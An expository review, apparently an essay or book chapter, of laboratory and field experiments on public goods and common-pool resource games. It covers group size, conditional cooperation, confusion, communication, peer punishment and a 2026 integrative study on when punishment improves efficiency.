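An experimenter cannot change the size of a group without also changing the MPCR or the group's total return from each unit contributed. Enlarging the group raises the total return if the MPCR is held constant, and reduces each member's share if the total return is held constant.

Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, ran two games with online workers who each played once. In the public goods game, each player had 10 cents and the MPCR was always 0.5. If everyone gave everything, each player ended up with 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of forty. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, a player who gave up 10 cents created 30 cents for the other players to share. Full cooperation therefore left everyone with 30 cents whether the group had two members or eleven, but in the group of eleven a single gift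 was worth only 3 cents to each of the others.

In the larger group, people gave more in the public goods game but cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. Barcelo and Capraro take the second result to be the pure effect of group size, because the benefit of full cooperation stayed the same. Isaac and colleagues also looked for a pure effect of group size, but they kept the MPCR the same. I don't think either choice is neutral. A lighthouse serves another ship at no loss to the rest, which is like a fixed MPCR, while a fixed grant divided among members is like a fixed benefit from full cooperation.

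Many goods lie in between, because the first contributions help a lot and later ones add little. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) reports an experiment on such a good, with 1,195 participants in groups of 3 to 100. Cooperating cost 10 cents. Each of the first ten cooperators brought everyone in the group 5 cents, and further cooperators added nothing. Cooperation rose with group size up to 15 people and then slowly declined.

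### Taking from a shared resource

In Walker, Gardner and Ostrom's appropriation game, eight self-interested users would in theory keep 39.5% of the largest possible surplus. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each kept about 37%, very close to the prediction.

Groups whose members had 25 tokens each did much worse. Their surplus averaged about −3% of the maximum over the whole session, so they would have earned slightly more by leaving the resource alone. They lost heavily in the early rounds and did better later. The equilibrium is the same with 25 tokens, but players have far more room to overinvest.

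People thus give away half their money in the public goods game but show little restraint in the appropriation game. Part of the reason may be that mistakes in a standard public goods game always look like generosity, because the selfish choice is to give nothing and nobody can give less. In the appropriation game, the selfish choice is to invest 8 tokens, and a confused player can invest too many or too few. Some of the giving in public goods games may therefore be error, and economists and biologists disagree about how much.

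### Giving what others give

One explanation is that many people are willing to give if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a way to measure this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). Players in groups of four have 20 tokens each, and the MPCR is 0.4. Each player chooses an ordinary contribution and also fills in a table showing how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A random draw picks one member of the group whose table will count. The other three make their ordinary contributions, and the chosen player gives the amount listed in their table for that average. Any row could determine what a player gives, so players have a reason to fill in every row honestly.

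A selfish player would enter zero in every row. About a third of the players in the 2001 experiment did so, and half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same method with 140 students in Zurich. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders. Another 12% gave more as the others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted none of these patterns. The students also played ten ordinary rounds, each in a new group, and estimated in each round what the others would give.

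Most conditional cooperators did not fully match the others. The average table was close to

own contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat what they gave last time. If contributions start at 8 tokens, they fall to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8 and 2.1, and level off at about 1.7. Contributions decline even without free riders because each person gives somewhat less than they expect from the others, who then lower their own expectations.

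Contributions in the experiment fell more slowly than this, because people only partly adjusted their expectations to what they had just seen. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds using each student's table and this partial adjustment, the simulated contributions closely followed the actual decline. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been, because they had estimated the strength of each influence from the same ten rounds. The tables were also only a rough guide to individuals, with a correlation of 0.4 between the average contribution in a student's table and what the student gave in the ordinary rounds.

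### Confusion and learning

Someone who misunderstood the game might fill in the table the same way. For example, a player might think that matching the others earns the most money.

There is good evidence that some players are confused. Ledyard reports an experiment by Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Hideki Yamaguchi with an MPCR of 1.43, so giving everything was best for both the giver and the group. Players still gave only 40% on average. Neither selfishness nor kindness explains why they held back, though spite might. Palfrey and Prisbrey, in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, varied what players earned on the tokens they kept, so that giving was sometimes more profitable. They found more free riding than usual, and giving declined very little over time. According to Ledyard, a simple rule based on a player's own returns correctly predicted 83% of choices.

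In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), James Andreoni tried to separate confusion from kindness. He paid some players according to how their scores ranked, so one player could gain only at another's expense and the group could not benefit from cooperating. Those who still gave had probably misunderstood the game. Andreoni estimated that about three quarters of players in the usual game cooperated, around half of them out of confusion and half out of kindness. He attributed the decline in cooperation to "frustrated attempts at kindness" rather than to learning.

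In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people fill in the contribution table knowing that they were playing with computers, so no other person could benefit from what they gave. The players still divided into free riders and apparent conditional cooperators, and those who understood the game less well gave more.

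Fischbacher and Gächter had taken precautions against confusion. Their students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before anyone could start. Half the sessions also began with the ordinary rounds, and students who had already played ten rounds filled in much the same tables as those who had not. If the tables reflected simple mistakes, that experience should have changed them. Burton-Chellew and colleagues replied that people can pass the standard questions and still not know how to earn the most. A defender of conditional cooperation could answer that people may treat computers as they are used to treating other people.

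The two sides also disagree about why giving declines. Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games in 2021 and found that giving fell faster where players had more influence over their own earnings, and so could more easily learn that giving cost them money. In 2022 Burton-Chellew re-examined the revival of giving after a restart, which had seemed to be evidence against learning. The revival also occurred among people who knew they were playing with computers. Among people playing with one another, it disappeared when group members could not see what anyone had given, which suggests that some of them had been giving strategically.

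In Zurich, 55% of participants filled in their tables as a fair-minded person might, but the computer experiments are a good reason not to treat this as the share who want to be fair. The explanation of the decline holds whatever their motives, because contributions will fall if people give somewhat less than they expect from others and revise their expectations as they go.

### Forests in Ethiopia

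If the contribution table measured only confusion about an unfamiliar game, it should not predict how people manage a real commons. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2010 with 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Group members played a two-person version of the game for money, deciding how much they would give for each amount the other person might give. The researchers used these answers to calculate the share of conditional cooperators in each group. They measured the state of the forest by counting young trees per hectare and asked members how much time they spent patrolling.

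About a third of the players were conditional cooperators, but the share varied widely between groups. Groups with more conditional cooperators had more young trees, and their members spent more time on patrol. These differences are hard to explain if cooperation in the game reflects only a misunderstanding of the rules.

The correlation does not show that conditional cooperators caused the forests to do better. Living in a group that already managed its forest well could have taught people to expect cooperation and to return it. A respected leader could have encouraged both cooperation in the game and care for the trees. The researchers controlled for some differences between groups, such as distance from a market, but could not assign conditional cooperators to groups at random. The study also does not show what conditional cooperators achieve without enforcement, since they patrolled the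 forests to catch rule-breakers.

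## Experiments with communication and punishment

In theory, letting people talk should not change what they do in a social dilemma if nobody can enforce a promise. A player who has promised to cooperate still earns more by defecting. The others have no reason to believe the promise, and would earn more by defecting even if they did. Game theorists call such conversation cheap talk.

### Ten minutes of discussion

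In 1977 Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee tested this prediction on groups of eight people, who played once for fairly large sums. If all eight cooperated, each earned $2.50, and if all eight defected, nobody earned anything. Defecting always gave a player $8 more than cooperating and took $1.50 from each of the others, so a lone defector earned $10.50.

Everyone chose in private, but the groups differed in what they did beforehand. In groups with no contact, 30% of players cooperated. Other groups first spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, estimating how many people in Eugene, Oregon, were at various income levels, and 32% of their members cooperated. Among players who discussed the dilemma itself, 72% cooperated. In the last set of groups, members discussed the dilemma and then took turns saying what they would do, and 71% cooperated.

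The 32% figure rules out the idea that people cooperate just because a short chat has made them acquainted. The promises made no difference either. Every player promised to cooperate, which made sense whether or not they intended to, and 29% then defected. Dawes cautions that the experimenters had required these promises, and that a promise that came out of the group's own discussion might have more effect.

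Two experiments suggest that discussion does more than help people see which choice is best for the group. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports that Isaac, McCue and Plott told players in a public goods experiment how to maximize the group's earnings, and cooperation did not improve. Moir did the same in an appropriation game, where players choose how much to take from a shared resource, and the advice affected only the next round.

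A moral appeal raised cooperation about as much as discussion had, although the players never spoke to one another. Dawes and other colleagues read them a 938-word sermon on group benefit, exploitation, whales and ethics. The sermon made it obvious what the experimenters wanted, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from conscience.

In most later experiments, communication increased cooperation. In Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of these experiments, the effect was about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), which is large by the standards of psychology. Face-to-face discussion helped more than written messages.

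### Talk and fines on a shared resource

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let players of the appropriation game talk, fine one another, or do both. After seeing how much each person had invested in the resource, a player could pay a fee to fine someone. Players appeared on the screen only as computer numbers, so nobody knew whom they were fining.

Ostrom's 2002 chapter gives average results for these experiments. The figures below show the share of the largest possible surplus kept by groups of eight, with 25 tokens per member.

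| What players could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to allow fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without talk reduced overuse, but players fined one another so often that they ended up worse off than they would have been without fines. Groups that talked and then voted for fines spent only 3% of the possible surplus on them, because 4% of their decisions broke the agreement. These groups had chosen to have fines, however, so their members may have been more willing to cooperate from the start.

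Players used their discussions to work out the best total and divide it up. When they could meet again after each round, they also scolded whoever had cheated, though they could tell only from the total that somebody had. Talk worked better when players had less scope to cheat. Groups with 10 tokens each kept 99% of the possible surplus if they could talk repeatedly, compared with 34% if they could not. Ostrom likens these groups to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws, and the groups with 25 tokens to farmers with chainsaws.

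In the long-lasting pastures and irrigation systems that Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* (1990), users likewise agreed on their own limits, watched one another and fined people who broke the rules. These cases fit the laboratory results, but the users also knew one another and expected to remain neighbours, so it is unclear how much talk or fines contributed to their cooperation.

Punishment may not always add to what communication achieves. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, another experiment on common-pool resources, found that punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could communicate. Communication was much more effective and worked without punishment.

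### Paying to punish

Peer punishment means paying to reduce another group member's earnings. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested it on 112 students in Zurich who could not communicate with each other. The students played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens per member and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order.

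In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. As in Andreoni's experiment, Partners stayed together and Strangers changed groups every round. The computer shuffled the order in which it listed contributions, so even Partners could not build individual reputations.

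Selfish players would never pay to punish in the last round and so, working backwards, would never punish or contribute in any round. The students behaved very differently:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

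In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of Partners contributed everything they had. Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of the group, and they punished larger shortfalls more heavily. A Partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut that round's earnings by about two thirds.

Higher contributions made the groups richer only after several rounds. Partners earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds and more from the fourth onwards. Strangers earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. By the final round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% for Partners and 10% for Strangers.

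Punishment is itself a public good, because everyone benefits when a free rider starts to contribute, but only the punisher pays. When Strangers who had held something back were punished, they gave more in the next round 78% of the time, by an average of 3.8 tokens. At an MPCR of 0.4, that increase was worth about 1.5 tokens to each member of their next group, which probably did not include the punisher. A selfish player would leave punishing to others, just as members of a large group would leave others to pay for Olson's selective incentives.

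In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) never matched the same two players twice, so punishers could not benefit later. Punishers paid 1 token for every 3 deducted from the target. Even so, 84% of the 240 students punished somebody at least once.

### Punishing the generous

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities and published the results in 2008. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Researchers call this antisocial punishment. It was common in Athens, Muscat and Riyadh and rare in Boston, Nottingham and Zurich. Contributions were generally lower where it was common.

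*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) sorts these players by whom they punished. In Boston, where people gave 18 of their 20 tokens on average, 45% of players punished only those who gave less than they did, and 10% punished both those who gave less and those who gave more. In Athens, 10% punished only those who gave less, and 55% punished both groups. In most cities, few people punished only those who gave more. Many antisocial punishers may therefore have been objecting to anyone who gave a different amount than they did.

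Herrmann and colleagues explained antisocial punishment as revenge by low contributors on those they suspected of punishing them. The 2021 study tested this with 192 students in Haifa. If revenge were the motive, there should be less antisocial punishment when players never meet again, but there was about as much as in fixed groups. Players who had just lost more to punishment also did not spend more on punishing high contributors in the next round. A player could still take revenge on generous people in general, which the comparison between fixed and changing groups would not detect.

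Revenge is easier to study when players know who punished them. In an experiment published in 2008, Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Contributions then fell towards zero about as fast as in groups that could not punish.

In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) repeated the test with 336 students in York, some deciding alone and others in teams of three. Contributions held up better over time when players could punish and retaliate, but neither average contributions nor earnings were significantly higher. With only 10 to 12 groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. Players retaliated about as strongly against people who had punished low contributors as against those who had punished high ones. Anger seems to have driven both the first punishment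 and the retaliation, judging by the teams' chat logs.

Ten or fifteen rounds may also be too few to judge the effects of punishment. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the long games, groups that could punish ended up earning more than groups that could not, because they seldom needed to punish once contributions were high. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that this gain could disappear where one round affects the next. For example, a farmer who has just paid a heavy fine may have less to contribute to the canal next year.

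### Varying fourteen things at once

By then, experimenters had found many conditions that seemed to affect whether punishment pays, but most studies had varied only one or two at a time. The studies also differed in group size, stakes, length and much else, so their results were hard to combine.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game together. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could reward one another, and some could see what the others had earned. The MPCR, the cost of punishing and the amount deducted from the target also varied. The study covered 360 versions of the game, with 7,100 participants and 147,618 decisions. *Science* published the paper in April 2026.

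The versions came in pairs, identical except that only one allowed punishment. The first wave covered 320 versions, nearly all played by one group each, to sample as many combinations as possible. The second covered 40 new versions chosen at random, each played by about ten groups, to test what the researchers had learned from the first.

The researchers used normalized efficiency to compare such different games. A group scores 0 if it earns what it would with no contributions, and 1 if it earns what it would with full contributions and no spending on punishments or rewards. For example, four players with 20 coins each and an MPCR of 0.5 earn 80 coins in total if nobody contributes and 160 if everybody contributes everything. If they end up with 128 coins after punishment, their score is (128 − 80)/(160 − 80), or 0.6.

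| | First wave, without punishment | First wave, with punishment | Second wave, without punishment | Second wave, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Average normalized efficiency | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Efficiency where punishment did most harm | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Efficiency where punishment did most good | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

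Punishment raised contributions and lowered average efficiency in both waves, although the smaller loss in the second wave could just barely be due to chance. In the first wave, contributions of 80% would have produced an efficiency of about 0.80 if punishment had cost nothing. Actual efficiency was 0.63, so the cost of punishment reduced it by about 0.17, more than twice the gain from the extra contributions.

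The estimated effect of punishment on efficiency varied widely around the average, from a 44% loss to a 43% gain in the first wave and from a 44% loss to a 29% gain in the second. These extremes probably overstate the true range, since the largest and smallest of twenty uncertain estimates are usually due partly to chance. The researchers calculated that a little over a third of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between the games, and the rest was noise.

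### Predicting when punishment helps

If the differences between games are real, they should be predictable. Alsobay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to forecast the second. For each new game, the model predicted the efficiency of groups with punishment from the 14 features and the efficiency of groups without punishment. They gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 experts, six of whom had published papers on public goods games.

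The forecasts were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the first-wave average. The model scored 0.53. The experts' average forecast scored 0.02 and the public's 0.05, and none of the 553 people beat the model.

The model had the advantage of being trained on games run on the same software with the same kind of participants. There were only 20 new pairs of games to predict, and the 95% interval for the model's lead over the experts just includes zero. Surprisingly, though, specialists did no better than the public at judging how the features would combine.

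To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the new games and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Shuffling whether groups could chat raised the error by 60%. The error rose by 18% for whether the money started in the players' own accounts or in the group's, 11.5% for the number of rounds, and 4.6% for the option to reward others.

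Punishment consistently worked better in groups that could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish, so that members don't all punish one free rider and ignore another. Their study did not test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the appropriation experiments, where fines left groups worse off until the players could talk.

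In the newer study, longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. This is in tension with the 50-round experiment, in which punishment left players better off without any communication. The results may differ because no game in the newer study lasted more than 30 rounds, or because of the other settings that the earlier experiment held fixed.

Starting the money in the group account made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw all or nothing. An experiment that tested only one of these rules would have given a misleading answer about the other.

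The model's predictions barely changed with the number of coins a punishment took from its target for each coin spent, although experimenters had given such details a good deal of attention. The model may have missed a real effect because it fit chance patterns in the first wave. The study also tested only penalties of 1 to 4 coins per coin spent, and a far harsher one might work differently.

All the participants came from two online recruitment platforms, and the researchers treated them as one kind of population. The experiments in 16 cities give good reason to expect different results elsewhere. The games also had no separate stage for retaliation, and no group had more than 20 members.

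In 1980 Dawes warned against generalizing from small-group experiments, calling them "lousy simulations of the social dilemmas with which most of us are concerned". The most serious dilemmas involve thousands or millions of people, most of whom have little in common with American students. Dawes thought experiments could still test general ideas about why people cooperate, on the assumption that roughly the same motives operate in small and large groups. But Dawes considered communication among millions of people impossible, whereas eight people can discuss a problem in ten minutes.
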